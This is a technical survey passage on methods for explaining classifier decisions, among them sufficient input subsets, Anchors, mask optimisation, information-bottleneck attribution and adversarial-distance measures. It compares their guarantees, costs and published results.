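Inception v3, a common image classifier, takes images of 89,401 pixels, so the first pass of SIS on one image would need about four billion runs of the classifier. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduces a faster version, Batched Gradient SIS.

This method replaces the separate trials with a gradient, which measures how quickly the score would change if each pixel faded slightly towards the fill. One backward pass through the network computes this for every pixel. The method removes the k pixels whose fading would lower the score least, computes a new gradient for the remaining image, and repeats. It then builds the subset by restoring whole batches in the reverse order of their removal. With k = 100, removing all the pixels takes about 900 gradients, and ten graphics processors handled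 32 images in one or two minutes.

The method tests the final subset on the network, so the subset is still guaranteed to be sufficient. However, it may now include a feature that could be dropped on its own. With k = 2, the method first removes features 3 and 4 from the toy, then features 1 and 2. Restoring the second batch gives {1, 2}, although {1} is enough. The remaining features, {3, 4}, score −2, so the search stops without finding {2, 3}.

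The gradient adds another source of error because it describes the effect of fading a feature slightly, not removing it completely. The two agree in the toy example, where the score is linear, but a neural network's score can change unevenly as a feature fades. Even with k = 1 on CIFAR-10, the gradient version chose many more pixels near the edges of the image than the original method did. Both methods found sufficient subsets, many of which looked meaningless to people. A map of the chosen pixels therefore partly reflects the search algorithm. The gradient version also needs access to the network's internals, which an outside auditor may not have.

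### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) searches in the opposite direction. An anchor is a rule made of conditions that the input meets, for example that a review contains both "not" and "bad". The method generates random variations of the input to test each rule. A rule's precision is the share of variations meeting the rule that get the same decision as the original input, so it measures sampled sufficiency. Its coverage is the share of all variations that meet the rule. The method looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least 95%.

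The Anchors search starts with an empty rule, tries adding each possible condition, estimates the precision of the resulting rules, and extends the best ones. With the same random fills as in the previous section, the empty rule in the toy example has a precision of 62.5%. Requiring feature 1 to equal 1 raises this to 100%, with a coverage of 50%. The rule that features 2 and 3 both equal 1 is just as precise but covers only 25% of inputs. Anchors therefore returns feature 1 alone, whereas SIS would return both subsets.

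Estimating precision takes the most computation, and it requires more samples when the candidates are close. Ribeiro and colleagues use a method from research on multi-armed bandits, the problem of finding the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each play is one run of the model on a random variation. The method keeps a lower and an upper bound on every rule's precision. It draws new samples for the rule that currently looks most precise and for whichever other rule has the highest upper bound. It stops when the second rule's upper bound is no more than 0.1 above the first rule's lower bound. Without this tolerance, sampling could continue indefinitely when two rules are equally precise, as the rules for features 2 and 3 are in the toy example.

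A purely greedy search can't undo a bad early choice, so Anchors keeps the ten best rules at each stage instead of one. It can also discard many candidates early, because a rule that covers less than the best anchor found so far can't gain coverage from added conditions.

Random fills make Anchors less likely to miss combinations of features, which is a risk when a search builds upward. The classifier from the earlier example awards three points for features 1 and 2 together. With zeros as the fill, adding feature 1 alone gained nothing. With random fills, feature 2 is present half the time by chance, so requiring feature 1 raises the precision from 34% to 56%, while requiring feature 3 raises it only to 44%. The search therefore picks feature 1 or 2 first, then the other, and finds the right pair.

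Unlike SIS, coverage indicates where else an explanation applies. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether this helps by showing 26 students, who had taken or were taking a machine learning course, explanations of a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The students then predicted the model's output for new people and could answer "I don't know". After one anchor, they answered for only 43% of the people but were right every time they answered. After one LIME explanation, they answered for 89% and were right in 68% of those answers. After a second explanation, accuracy on this dataset was 87% with anchors and 90% with LIME. The students were quicker with anchors in both rounds.

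The sampling is slow with large models. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) measured an average of 513 seconds per explanation when the language model Llama 3 8B classified short film reviews. Smaller models took between 0.2 and 61 seconds. To save time, they store unfinished rules with a precision of about 80% and reuse them. For a new review, the method finds the most similar earlier one, replaces each word in its stored rule with the closest word in the new review, and adds conditions until the precision reaches 95%. This reduced the average time to 59 seconds but lengthened the rules from an average of 4.3 conditions to 5.4.

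### Choosing the threshold and the feature unit

An auditor who wants to know why a bank refused a loan should use the bank's threshold. With a higher threshold, the search instead finds which features are enough for a confident decision. In the toy example, {1} is sufficient at a threshold of 0.5, but the search needs {1, 2} at 2 and {1, 2, 3} at 4.5.

With more than two categories, a threshold above 50% probability ensures that the chosen category stays ahead of all the others. Carter and colleagues used 70% for digits, and their later work on images used 90% and 99%. Such percentages can't be compared directly between networks, because many networks are overconfident. In the later work, Carter and colleagues adjusted a network called ResNet18 so that its confidence better matched how often it was right. At the 99% threshold, the average subset grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image, and the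 number of test images that reached the threshold fell from 8,596 to 5,934 out of 10,000. For another network, VGG16, that number fell from 9,048 to 23.

The choice of feature unit affects how many times the classifier must be run and what the result means. Dividing a large photograph into 100 patches reduces the first pass of SIS from four billion runs to 5,050. The guarantee then applies to patches, so a patch may be indispensable because of a few of its pixels even if the rest are irrelevant. For colour images, Carter and colleagues treat a pixel's three colour values as one feature, since withholding only the red value would leave much of the pixel visible.

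The units added or removed don't have to be the model's direct inputs. To explain a program that labels words as nouns or verbs, Ribeiro and colleagues used the grammatical types of the neighbouring words as features. One resulting rule was that "play" is a noun when a determiner such as "a" comes before it. In a table, a rule based on an exact number, such as an income of £31,250, would apply to almost nobody else, so Anchors uses ranges. The Alan Turing Institute warns that dividing a continuous feature into ranges can lose detail and create arbitrary cut-offs.

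### Ties, local minima and oversized subsets

A tie occurs when removing any of several features would leave the same score, so the order of removal depends on arbitrary details of the program. For one CIFAR-10 network, ResNet20, the surviving pixels clustered along the bottom edge of the images. Carter and colleagues suspected ties, and when they added a little random noise to the scores to break them differently each time, the cluster moved towards the centre. Ties are most common when a model outputs only its decision and not its score. In the toy example, removing any one feature would leave a "yes", so the search might discard feature 1 first and report {2, 3} before {1}. Repeating the search with ties broken at random is a simple way to detect the problem.

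A local minimum occurs when the score falls during removal and later recovers. In one image of a handwritten 9, the network's confidence dropped below the 70% threshold, then rose above it again as SIS removed more pixels. Stopping at the first drop would have given a much larger subset than the one SIS found by continuing until it had removed every pixel. A plot of the score at every step shows these dips, and a deep one suggests that there may be other small subsets that the search did not visit.

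Subsets also grow when an input is close to the decision boundary, where almost any change reverses the decision. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the income model predicted that a man earned more than $50,000, with a probability of only 57%. His anchor needed nine of the twelve available features, including his age range, race, marital status and occupation. The search can always return a rule that lists every feature, but such a rule applies to hardly anyone else. The long anchor accurately reflects how fragile the decision was, but it gives little idea of which features mattered most. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such cases.

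## Optimising a mask by gradient

SIS and Anchors decide feature by feature what to keep. A mask records such choices as a list of numbers, 1 for a kept feature and 0 for a withheld one. If the numbers may also lie between 0 and 1, a search can adjust them all at once by following the gradient of the model's score. For photographs, this takes far less computation than testing pixels one at a time. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) used 300 gradient steps in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. Like Batched Gradient SIS, the method needs access to the network's internals.

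### Preserving and deleting

Let m be the mask, x(m) the masked image and f_c the model's score for class c. With a fixed fill, each pixel of x(m) is m times the real pixel plus (1 − m) times the fill, so a mask value of 0.5 gives an even mixture. The search comes in two forms:

- Preserving: minimise −f_c(x(m)) + λ₁·(sum of m) + λ₂·(roughness of m)
- Deleting: minimise f_c(x(m)) + λ₁·(sum of 1 − m) + λ₂·(roughness of m)

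The preserving form is used to find a small region that keeps the score high, which is a sufficient subset. The deleting form is used to find a small region whose removal lowers the score, which is closer to the flipping sets of the first section. The roughness term sums the differences between neighbouring mask values, so it penalises a ragged mask more than a compact one. The two λs set the weights of the penalties.

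For the toy classifier, with 0 as the fill and no roughness penalty, the best mask depends heavily on λ₁. Keeping a feature adds its weight to the score but incurs a penalty of λ₁, so the best mask keeps exactly the features whose weight exceeds λ₁. When λ₁ is 0.5, it keeps features 1, 2 and 3; at 2, it keeps features 1 and 2; and at 3.5, it keeps only feature 1. No value of λ₁ yields {2, 3}. In the deleting form, setting λ₁ to 3.5 removes only feature 1 and leaves the decision at "yes", while setting it to 2 removes features 1 and 2 and reverses the decision. One has to find a suitable value by trial.

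A mask with values between 0 and 1 keeps some features only partly, so it has to be rounded before it counts as a subset. It then has to be tested again, because rounding can change the decision. For example, a mask that keeps half of feature 1 and half of feature 2 gives the toy a score of 0.5, which is just enough for a "yes", but rounding both values down changes the decision to "no".

Because the result is an edited image, anyone can check it by making further edits. Fong and Vedaldi's mask for a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce" picked out the spoon. When they blurred the spoon and the jar of sauce separately, blurring the spoon lowered the score more. They suggest that the training photographs of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars.

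### Fixing the area

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that score, size and roughness have no common unit. Different prices give different masks, and nothing says which to prefer. They fix the size instead. For a chosen fraction a of the image, the search looks for

the mask m with the highest f_c(x(m)), among smooth masks whose values sum to a × (number of pixels)

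and repeats this for areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The answer is the smallest area whose score reaches a threshold, which they set at the score of the full image.

To hold the area fixed, they sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with a list of zeros followed by the right number of ones. With four features and an area of one half, the target list is 0, 0, 1, 1. The penalty is the squared difference between the two lists, which pushes the mask towards both the right area and values of 0 or 1. The penalty still has a weight, but they make it so large that its exact value has little effect on which mask is selected.

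The mask size that Fong and colleagues report is better read as an upper limit on the smallest sufficient area than as its exact value. They conclude that no smaller mask can score as high, which would follow if their search had found the best mask at every smaller area. But gradient steps on a neural network can get stuck at a mask that scores higher than similar masks without being the best overall. They also tried only six areas and only smooth masks.

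On 98.45% of the validation photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, the score never fell as the area grew towards the reported size. The search chose a new mask for each area, selecting the pixels that helped most, so this result doesn't show that adding pixels is usually harmless. In a photograph of a porcupine, about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image.

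### Masks that create evidence

Neither form requires the evidence to be in the original image. Wherever a mask switches from real pixels to fill, it makes an edge, and enough edges in the right places form a pattern that the network responds to. Adversarial attacks also follow the gradient towards such patterns, so the optimiser finds them easily. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, a mask that should have deleted a pole left it alone and put sharp shapes in the sky, and the network stopped recognising the image anyway.

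A mask like this can pass the sufficiency test, because the network does output the class for the masked image. In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) therefore tested whether the search would produce explanations where none should exist. They took an entirely black image and searched for evidence of 998 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, leaving out the classes that the network assigned to the black image and to the blank starting image. On all four networks they tried, the undefended search produced an "explanation" for every one of the 998 classes.

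The input was a black image, with no iguana in it. The fill was grey, and the mask had separate values for red, green and blue at each pixel, so the optimiser could set each colour channel separately to a level between black and grey.

They ran a second test on 1,000 photographs that the network had classified with very high confidence, this time requesting the class it considered least likely. From a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, the undefended search made an image that the network classified as a limousine with a probability of 1. The table shows how often each search succeeded in producing an absent class:

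| Network | Photographs, undefended | Photographs, defended | Black image, undefended | Black image, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 100% | 0.2% | 100% | 0.1% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.1% |
| ResNet50 | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |

The defence works inside the network. A neuron's output roughly indicates how strongly some pattern, such as an edge or part of an object, is present at one place in the image. Let h(x) be that output for the original image and h(e) the output for the masked one. Where h(x) is positive, Wagner and colleagues want

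0 ≤ h(e) ≤ h(x)

and where it is negative, the same with the signs reversed. Masking may weaken a pattern that was there, but it may not strengthen one or add one. At each step, the method does the following:

1. It runs the masked image through the network and compares every neuron with its recorded value for the original image.
2. It works backwards through the network to compute the gradient, but sets the gradient to zero at every neuron outside its permitted range.
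3. It updates the mask with what remains of the gradient.

The optimiser then receives no gradient for pushing a neuron past its limit. The defence doesn't change how the network computes its output, and it has no settings to tune. On VGG16, only two of the 1,000 photographs still produced a class that was absent from the image, both with low confidence. Wagner and colleagues assume that those two images contained some real evidence for the class.

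These results are convincing about invented evidence, since the undefended search never failed and the defended one almost always did. They don't establish that a mask for a class present in the image is the smallest possible, or that it shows everything the network used. The rule may also be stricter than necessary, because hiding part of an image can activate a neuron that this part was suppressing. The defence blocks that neuron too, even though the mask has added no false evidence.

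### What smooth and coarse masks cost

The older remedies restrict the mask instead of the gradient. Fong and Vedaldi shifted the mask randomly by a few pixels during the search so that it could not depend on exact positions, penalised roughness, and optimised a grid of only 28 × 28 values, which they enlarged eightfold and blurred. To check the result, they simplified the finished masks and applied them to 5,000 images with constant, noise and blur fills. The scores fell quickly with all three fills, which is good evidence that the masks did not depend on a pattern specific to one fill.

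Each value in such a grid controls a patch at least eight pixels wide, so the mask can't trace the wires of a fence or separate a harp from the hands playing it. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their masks did poorly on very small objects.

Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, measured both the benefit and the drawback of requiring a mask to be smooth. They counted the edges in the masked image that were absent from the original and divided by the number of edges in the original. On 500 ImageNet photographs, masks without a smoothness constraint scored extremely high, and one of them produced an artificial barn. The smooth masks of Fong and colleagues scored close to zero, but they retained more of the image relative to the class probability they preserved, because they kept irrelevant detail next to the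 relevant detail.

ShearletX, a method by Kolek and colleagues, represents the image as a sum of small elongated ripples of various sizes, positions and directions, and its mask keeps or drops ripples instead of pixels. They prove that dropping ripples can't create a new edge in an idealised image of unlimited resolution, and they find few new edges in real images. ShearletX takes five times as long as smooth pixel masks. The proof also covers only edges, and a network might respond to other artificial patterns, such as a change of colour or texture.

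Whether fine detail in a mask helps depends on the images. Wagner and colleagues tested their masks on 89 photographs of the back of the eye, where diabetes can cause several kinds of damage. They counted a lesion as found if the mask overlapped at least half of it. They detected small red dots in 86% of the images that had them, compared with 50% for an earlier method with coarser maps. The coarser method did better on the other three kinds of lesion, for example 97.2% against 90.5% for haemorrhages.

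The separate colour values also suggested that the network relied on colour more for some classes than for others. Masks for school buses tended to keep the yellow, while masks for minivans kept mainly edges. To confirm this without a mask, Wagner and colleagues swapped the colour channels of photographs that the network had classified correctly. Only 8.3% of the school buses kept their label, compared with 83.3% of the minivans.

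### Measuring the flow in bits

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, apply the information bottleneck to a network that is already trained. They leave the image intact and add noise at a layer inside the network, then ask how little information each region can pass on while the classification survives. At each position, the method replaces the layer's value R with

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

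where ε is random noise with the mean and spread that R usually has. At λ = 1 the value passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise passes. Giving the noise the usual mean and spread keeps the later layers from receiving values of an unfamiliar size.

The cost of letting a value through is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Z and pure noise. For a value s standard deviations from its mean, this comes to

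½[(1 − λ)² + λ²s² − 1 − 2 ln(1 − λ)]

divided by ln 2 to convert it to bits. For a value one standard deviation from the mean, λ = 0 costs nothing, λ = 0.5 costs 0.64 bits and λ = 0.9 costs 3.2 bits. The search minimises the classification error plus β times the total cost, taking ten steps with ten noisy copies of the image each. Adding up the bits at each position gives a map, which the method stretches to the size of the image. In a photograph of monkeys in a tree, the faces pass up to 3 bits per pixel and the tree almost none.

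The formula assumes that the layer's values are independent and follow a bell curve. They generally don't, but Schulz and colleagues prove that the error can only make the estimate too high. A region with zero bits therefore passes no information, and if the classification is unchanged, the network didn't need that region, though it may still use it when there is no noise. In the toy example, a search that settled on {1} would give features 2 and 3 zero bits, although both contribute to the ordinary score. The guarantee applies to positions in the chosen layer, each of which draws on a patch of surrounding pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) criticises the stretching step as an approximation that works only for convolutional networks, and measures the information at the input instead.

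In an appendix, Schulz and colleagues report that ResNet-50 alone classified 76.0% of the images correctly. With noise masks fitted to each image, it classified 98.4% correctly at the recommended β, and 100% at a tenth of that. They attribute the improvement to the removal of evidence against the correct class. But the masks were fitted using the correct label, so they may be supplying part of the answer. When Schulz and colleagues trained a second network to predict the masks without access to the label, accuracy at the recommended β was 66.0%. Someone who wants to explain a mistaken decision should fit the mask to the network's own output, not to the correct label.

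Schulz and colleagues compared their maps with those of other methods in two ways. They measured how many of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object. On ResNet-50, 62.0% did, against 46.8% for the best competitor, Guided Grad-CAM. They also removed parts of the image in order of their scores and measured how the network's output changed. On this test the two methods scored nearly the same (0.571 and 0.577 with the larger tiles). Their method's large lead is therefore in matching people's judgement of where the object is, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

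*Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to models that match images with text. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) applies it to a model trained with bottlenecks that limit what information the parts of an image can pass to one another.

### EXP-CAM and Med-CAM

A mask can preserve a classifier's decision but change how the classifier reaches it. *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) also requires the mask to keep the classifier's internal values, called activations, close to those for the full image. A small network produces the mask, and the classifier stays fixed. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a network trained to predict masks for new images is an extra model that someone has to validate. EXP-CAM avoids part of this problem by training its mask network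 from scratch on each image, which takes seconds and is in effect another way of searching for one mask.

The objective has seven terms, and Suhail and colleagues choose the weights separately for each photograph. These are the weights for two of their examples:

| Term | What it penalises | House finch | Window shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation matching | Differences in internal values | 1.0 | 1.5 |
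| Cross-entropy | Low probability for the original class | 4.0 | 25 |
| KL divergence | Changes in the probabilities of all classes | 0.4 | 7.5 |
| Area | Pixels kept | 15 | 80 |
| Binarisation | Mask values between 0 and 1 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Total variation | Roughness | 15 | 35 |
| Robustness | Low probability for the original class when random noise fills the withheld pixels | 6 | 25 |

The robustness term is useful because a pattern that depends on the contrast with a plain fill is less likely to survive a noisy fill. But the objection that Fong and colleagues raised in 2019 applies more strongly to seven weights than to two. The mask covers nearly the whole image with activation matching alone, and the whole object without the area term, so its size depends partly on the researcher's choices.

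EXP-CAM kept about 5% of the pixels in a photograph of an Entlebucher dog, and ResNet-18's confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53. For handwritten digits, EXP-CAM kept 1–2%. Suhail and colleagues contrast this with abductive explanations, which cover much larger parts of the digit. The sizes are not directly comparable, because only abductive explanations have to hold for every value of the withheld pixels. Suhail and colleagues leave a formal guarantee of minimality to future work.

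The masks can still help diagnose mistakes. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025), a shorter first version of the method, describes a case in which ResNet-18 labelled a wooden toilet seat as a paint brush. The mask kept almost nothing except the decorative print on the seat.

Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2026), in *Med-CAM*, apply the same design to four kinds of medical image, with these classifiers:

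| Images | Classifier | Accuracy | Average confidence, full image | Average confidence, masked image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue slides | ViT-16 | 89% | 85% | 96% |
| Skin lesions | ConvNeXt-Small | 85% | 75% | 93% |
| Retinas | ResNet-18 | 79% | not given | not given |
| Brain scans | MobileNet-V2 | 82% | not given | not given |

The paper compares its masks with Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method, by showing examples of skin lesions. The masks look sharper in these examples, but a sharp outline does not measure faithfulness. The paper gives no figures for mask size or how often the masks kept the diagnosis.

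If a masked image reproduced every activation at one stage of the network exactly, the later stages would compute the same values and the decision would be the same. EXP-CAM and Med-CAM penalise only the average difference, so a few important activations can change while the average stays small. Matching activations also works against finding the smallest sufficient subset. In the toy example, {1} is enough for a "yes" but gives a score of 1, and only a subset containing features 1, 2 and 3 restores the full score of 5. A close match therefore favours keeping all the evidence that contributed, including evidence the decision did not need, though a doctor may want to see all of it.

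Wagner and colleagues' defence blocks increases in activation but permits decreases. Activation matching discourages both, though the optimiser can still increase an activation if doing so lowers the rest of the loss enough. Some mismatch remains, since confidence is higher on masked images and a perfect match would have left it unchanged. Suhail and colleagues attribute the rise to the removal of irrelevant background. Evidence created by the shape of the mask would also raise confidence, and they don't report a test with absent classes, which could help tell the two explanations apart.

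## Attacking the features outside the subset

The searches described so far replace the withheld features with something else, and their results depend on the replacement. Hsieh and colleagues instead hold the subset at its actual values and look for the smallest change to the other features that alters the decision. If a tiny change is enough, the decision depended on something outside the subset.

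Attacking the features outside the subset can reveal features that matter because something is absent. In a handwritten 1, the black area beside the stroke is part of the evidence, since white pixels there could turn the digit into a 7. A search that replaces pixels with black can't detect this because the area is already black, but an attack can turn those pixels white.

### Two distances

Let f(x) be the decision for input x, and let δ be a change added to x. The size of δ is its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual features. For a set A of features that may move, define

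g(A) = the length of the shortest δ for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and δ is zero outside A

Hsieh and colleagues use this to score a subset S in two ways:

- The withheld distance is g(features outside S). Higher is better, because the decision should be hard to change while S stays fixed.
- The chosen distance is g(S). Lower is better, because small changes to the right features should be enough to alter the decision.

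The withheld distance is a graded form of worst-case sufficiency. It measures how large the range can be before S stops being sufficient, whereas a test with a fixed range gives only a pass or a fail. The chosen distance measures something closer to necessity.

For the toy classifier, both distances have an exact formula. The full input scores 5 and the threshold is 0.5, so an attacker has to lower the score by 4.5. The smallest change that does this alters each movable feature in proportion to its weight, so the distance is 4.5 divided by the length of the vector of movable weights. If S is {1}, the movable weights are 3, 1 and 0, and their vector has length √10, so the withheld distance is 4.5/√10 ≈ 1.42.

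| Features in S | Withheld distance | Chosen distance |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.88 | none exists |
| 3 | 0.90 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 1.5 |
| 2, 3 | 1.13 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.13 |
| 1, 3 | 1.5 | 1.09 |
| 1, 2 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| 1, 2, 3 | no attack works | 0.88 |

With zeros as the fill, {1} and {2, 3} both passed and {2} failed. Under attack, {2, 3} is barely better than {2}, because feature 1 has by far the largest weight and the attack can still change it. As with worst-case sufficiency, adding a feature to S never makes the result worse.

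The distances also depend on which values are allowed. With {1} fixed, the shortest attack lowers feature 2 by 1.35, to −0.35, and feature 3 by 0.45. If features have to stay between 0 and 1, no attack is possible with {1} fixed.

### Running the attack

Neural networks have no such formula, and computing the exact distance is NP-hard. Hsieh and colleagues estimate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard adversarial attack, which they restrict to the movable features. For a given limit on the length of the change, it works like this:

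1. Compute the gradient of the model's score at the current input, and take a step that makes the current decision less likely.
2. Set the change to every fixed feature back to zero.
3. If the total change is now longer than the limit, shrink it to the limit.
4. Repeat, and record a success if the decision changes.

They run 100 steps, then use binary search to find the lowest limit at which the attack succeeds. In the toy example with {1} fixed, the attack succeeds at a limit of 2, fails at 1, succeeds at 1.5 and fails at 1.25, and the search converges on 1.42. The only difference from an ordinary attack is step 2, which adds almost no computation. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* uses the same kind of restricted attack while training a network to choose its own subsets. For decision trees and other models without useful gradients, Hsieh and colleagues suggest attacks that need only the model's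 decisions.

The attack can also aim at a particular wrong answer, to find out why the classifier chose 7 rather than 9, for example. When the target was 9, the method marked the upper left of one handwritten 7, where extra white pixels would close the loop. When the target was 2, it marked the lower right of the same image, where a horizontal stroke would complete a 2.

### Choosing the subset as a game

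The withheld distance can also guide the search for a subset, as a game between two players. The explainer fixes at most K features to make the shortest successful attack as long as possible. The attacker sees which features are fixed and looks for the shortest attack. In the toy example, the explainer's best choice is {1} when K is 1 and {1, 2} when K is 2. If the explainer optimises the chosen distance instead, the players cooperate, because both try to make the attack short.

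An image has too many subsets to try them all, so Hsieh and colleagues start from an empty set and add features greedily. Their simpler algorithm, Greedy, estimates the distance after adding each remaining feature and keeps the feature that gives the best result. Like any search that adds features one at a time, it can miss features that help only in combination.

Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" only if features 1 and 2 are both at least 0.5, and ignores feature 3. In the input, all three features equal 1. An attacker can change the decision by lowering either feature 1 or feature 2 by just over 0.5. Fixing only one of them doesn't help, because the attacker can still lower the other. A greedy search therefore scores all three features equally and may well choose feature 3.

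Greedy-AS (for "aggregation score") instead estimates how much each feature helps when some random set of other features is fixed too. Let S be the features chosen so far, T any set of the remaining ones, and v the withheld distance. The algorithm fits a linear regression, choosing a constant c and one weight wᵢ per remaining feature to minimise

the sum over all T of (c + the sum of wᵢ for i in T − v(S ∪ T))²

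It adds the features with the highest weights to S, then fits a new regression. In the first round, each weight equals the feature's Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power in game theory. The value is the average change in v from adding the feature to a set of other features, with every set counted equally.

In the three-feature example, suppose the attacker gives up at a distance of 2 and a failed attack counts as 2. Fixing feature 1 then raises the distance from 0.5 to 2 if feature 2 is already fixed, which is true of half the sets, and otherwise changes nothing. Feature 1 therefore gets a weight of 0.75. Feature 2 also gets 0.75 and feature 3 gets 0, which breaks the tie.

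An image has far too many feature sets to include them all in the regression, so Hsieh and colleagues sample 5,000 and add 5% of the features per round. Finding the top 20% of pixels took 13.6 seconds for a digit and 136 seconds for an ImageNet photograph. Ranking the photograph's pixels by the plain gradient took 0.024 seconds.

### Results on digits, photographs and text

Hsieh and colleagues compared the methods on 100 random examples per measure. They took the top 5%, 10% and so on up to 45% of each method's features, plotted the distance at each size, and reported the area under the curve.

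| Method | MNIST, withheld (higher is better) | MNIST, chosen (lower is better) | ImageNet, withheld (higher is better) | ImageNet, chosen (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 98.0 | 82.8 | 31.6 | 44.0 |
| Expected gradients | 93.2 | 91.1 | 26.9 | 48.8 |
| Plain gradients | 88.0 | 91.7 | 27.1 | 45.5 |
| Regression, one round only | 86.4 | 83.6 | 24.5 | 47.1 |
| Greedy | 83.6 | 171.6 | 21.2 | 58.5 |
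| Fong and Vedaldi's masks | 78.6 | 176.6 | 21.6 | 158.0 |
| SHAP | 75.5 | 101.5 | 18.3 | 60.0 |
| Random order | 64.4 | 193.8 | 18.0 | 56.1 |

(Expected gradients is a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many starting points instead of using one neutral input.)

Dividing an area by the 40 percentage points the curve spans gives an average distance. Greedy-AS's area of 98.0 on MNIST is an average distance of about 2.45, the length of a change that turns six pixels from black to white. The equivalent is about five pixels for plain gradients and between two and three for a random order. Greedy-AS is clearly better than the others, though its lead over expected gradients is only half its lead over plain gradients. On ImageNet, its lead over plain gradients on the chosen distance was not statistically significant.

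Greedy-AS scores worse than plain gradients on every measure without the regression, and it loses most of its advantage on the withheld distance without the repeated rounds. Hsieh and colleagues attribute the lost advantage to the single regression, which gives equal weight to interactions with all features when only interactions with the features already chosen matter.

They suggest that plain gradients do well because they don't depend on a fill value. Another, simpler reason is that many networks are close to linear over short distances. When a score is exactly linear, as in the toy example, fixing the K features with the largest gradients gives the longest possible withheld distance for any K, so the same choice is close to the best for these networks.

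The attack on questions from Yahoo! Answers moved the numerical vectors that represent the words. Greedy-AS scored 2.13 on the withheld distance, plain gradients scored 1.97, and a random order scored 1.71.

### A winner built for the measure

Greedy-AS is expected to win these comparisons because it searches for exactly what they measure. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge this and add tests that it does not directly optimise, mainly the insertion and deletion tests. These restore or remove features in order of importance and record how the model's output changes. When missing features were filled with random values, Greedy-AS won both tests on MNIST and the insertion test on ImageNet. SHAP won the deletion test on ImageNet, where lower scores are better, with 143 against 220 for Greedy-AS.

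Because SHAP's maps look noisy, Hsieh and colleagues suspect that it won by picking out pixels that are easy to disturb but have no meaning. The suspicion is reasonable, but it applies at least as much to Greedy-AS, which looks for easily disturbed pixels on purpose. A better defence of Greedy-AS is that, although SHAP also won the ImageNet deletion test with a black fill, Greedy-AS won it with each of the four lighter fills.

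They conclude that Greedy-AS is consistently among the top methods whatever the fill. On MNIST with a black fill, however, it came fourth of nine on insertion, behind three methods that assume a black fill themselves, and sixth on deletion. They argue that, in theory, Greedy-AS should do well because an attack is the worst possible replacement, so a subset that survives attacks should survive any other fill. As in the earlier comparison of fills on MNIST, this holds only if the fill stays within the distance the attack covered, and blacking out most of a digit usually goes well beyond six pixels.

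They also asked 30 people with a computer science background to mark the keywords in 30 questions. Greedy-AS matched their choices best overall, with an average precision of 0.76 against 0.73 for expected gradients. But the participants marked the words most relevant to the correct label, not to the model's output, and the model was right only 71% of the time. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the explanations are plausible to people than that they are faithful to the model.

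### When the attack fails

A successful attack proves that the subset is not sufficient for changes of that size, and anyone can check this by running the model on the altered input. If an attack fails, the subset may still be insufficient, because a better attack might have succeeded. Every withheld distance in the table is therefore an upper limit on the true distance, and any error makes the subset look better than it is.

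A search that maximises this estimate makes the problem worse, because it may favour subsets for which the attack's gradients are uninformative, even though a small change to the input would succeed. Hsieh and colleagues used PGD both to choose the subsets and to score them, so their results can't rule this out. Scoring the finished subsets with a different, stronger attack would be a fairer test. Hsieh and colleagues considered methods that prove a lower limit instead, but found them slow and often loose on ordinary networks.

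*AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of attack programs, shows how much the choice of attack matters. On one model, five implementations of PGD changed the decision every time, but their scores for closeness to the shortest known attack ranged from 77.4 to 96.9 out of 100. A later variant scored 99.5. These tests limited the largest change to any single feature instead of the Euclidean length, so the figures don't apply directly here, but the spread of almost 20 points between versions of the same algorithm is larger than most of the gaps between explanation methods on MNIST.

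More recently, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) strengthened the attack in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* by reusing earlier attempts. They free the features one at a time and keep each one free only if they can prove that the decision still holds. When an ordinary attack fails, they keep the changes from the previous attempt, which came as close as possible to altering the decision, and search only over the newly freed feature, from 128 starting points at once.

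In the toy example, suppose each feature may move by up to 1.2. Freeing feature 3 lowers the score to 3.8 at worst. When feature 2 is freed next, the attack moves only feature 2 and leaves feature 3 where it was. This lowers the score to 0.2 and changes the decision, so feature 2 has to stay fixed. De Palma and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 13 times on their smallest networks and attribute most of it to this attack.

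De Palma and colleagues also tested a much larger network, with about 230,000 internal units. They let the value of each pixel in a handwritten digit change by up to 0.25 and spent about four hours on each of three images. On average, 452 of the 784 pixels remained in the explanation. The attack had not changed the decision for any of them, and they remained only because no proof had finished in time. When the researchers let such unresolved pixels change as well, which gave the attack more room, it succeeded for 207 pixels on average and the whole search took 74 minutes. The 452 earlier failures were therefore very weak evidence that no attacks existed.

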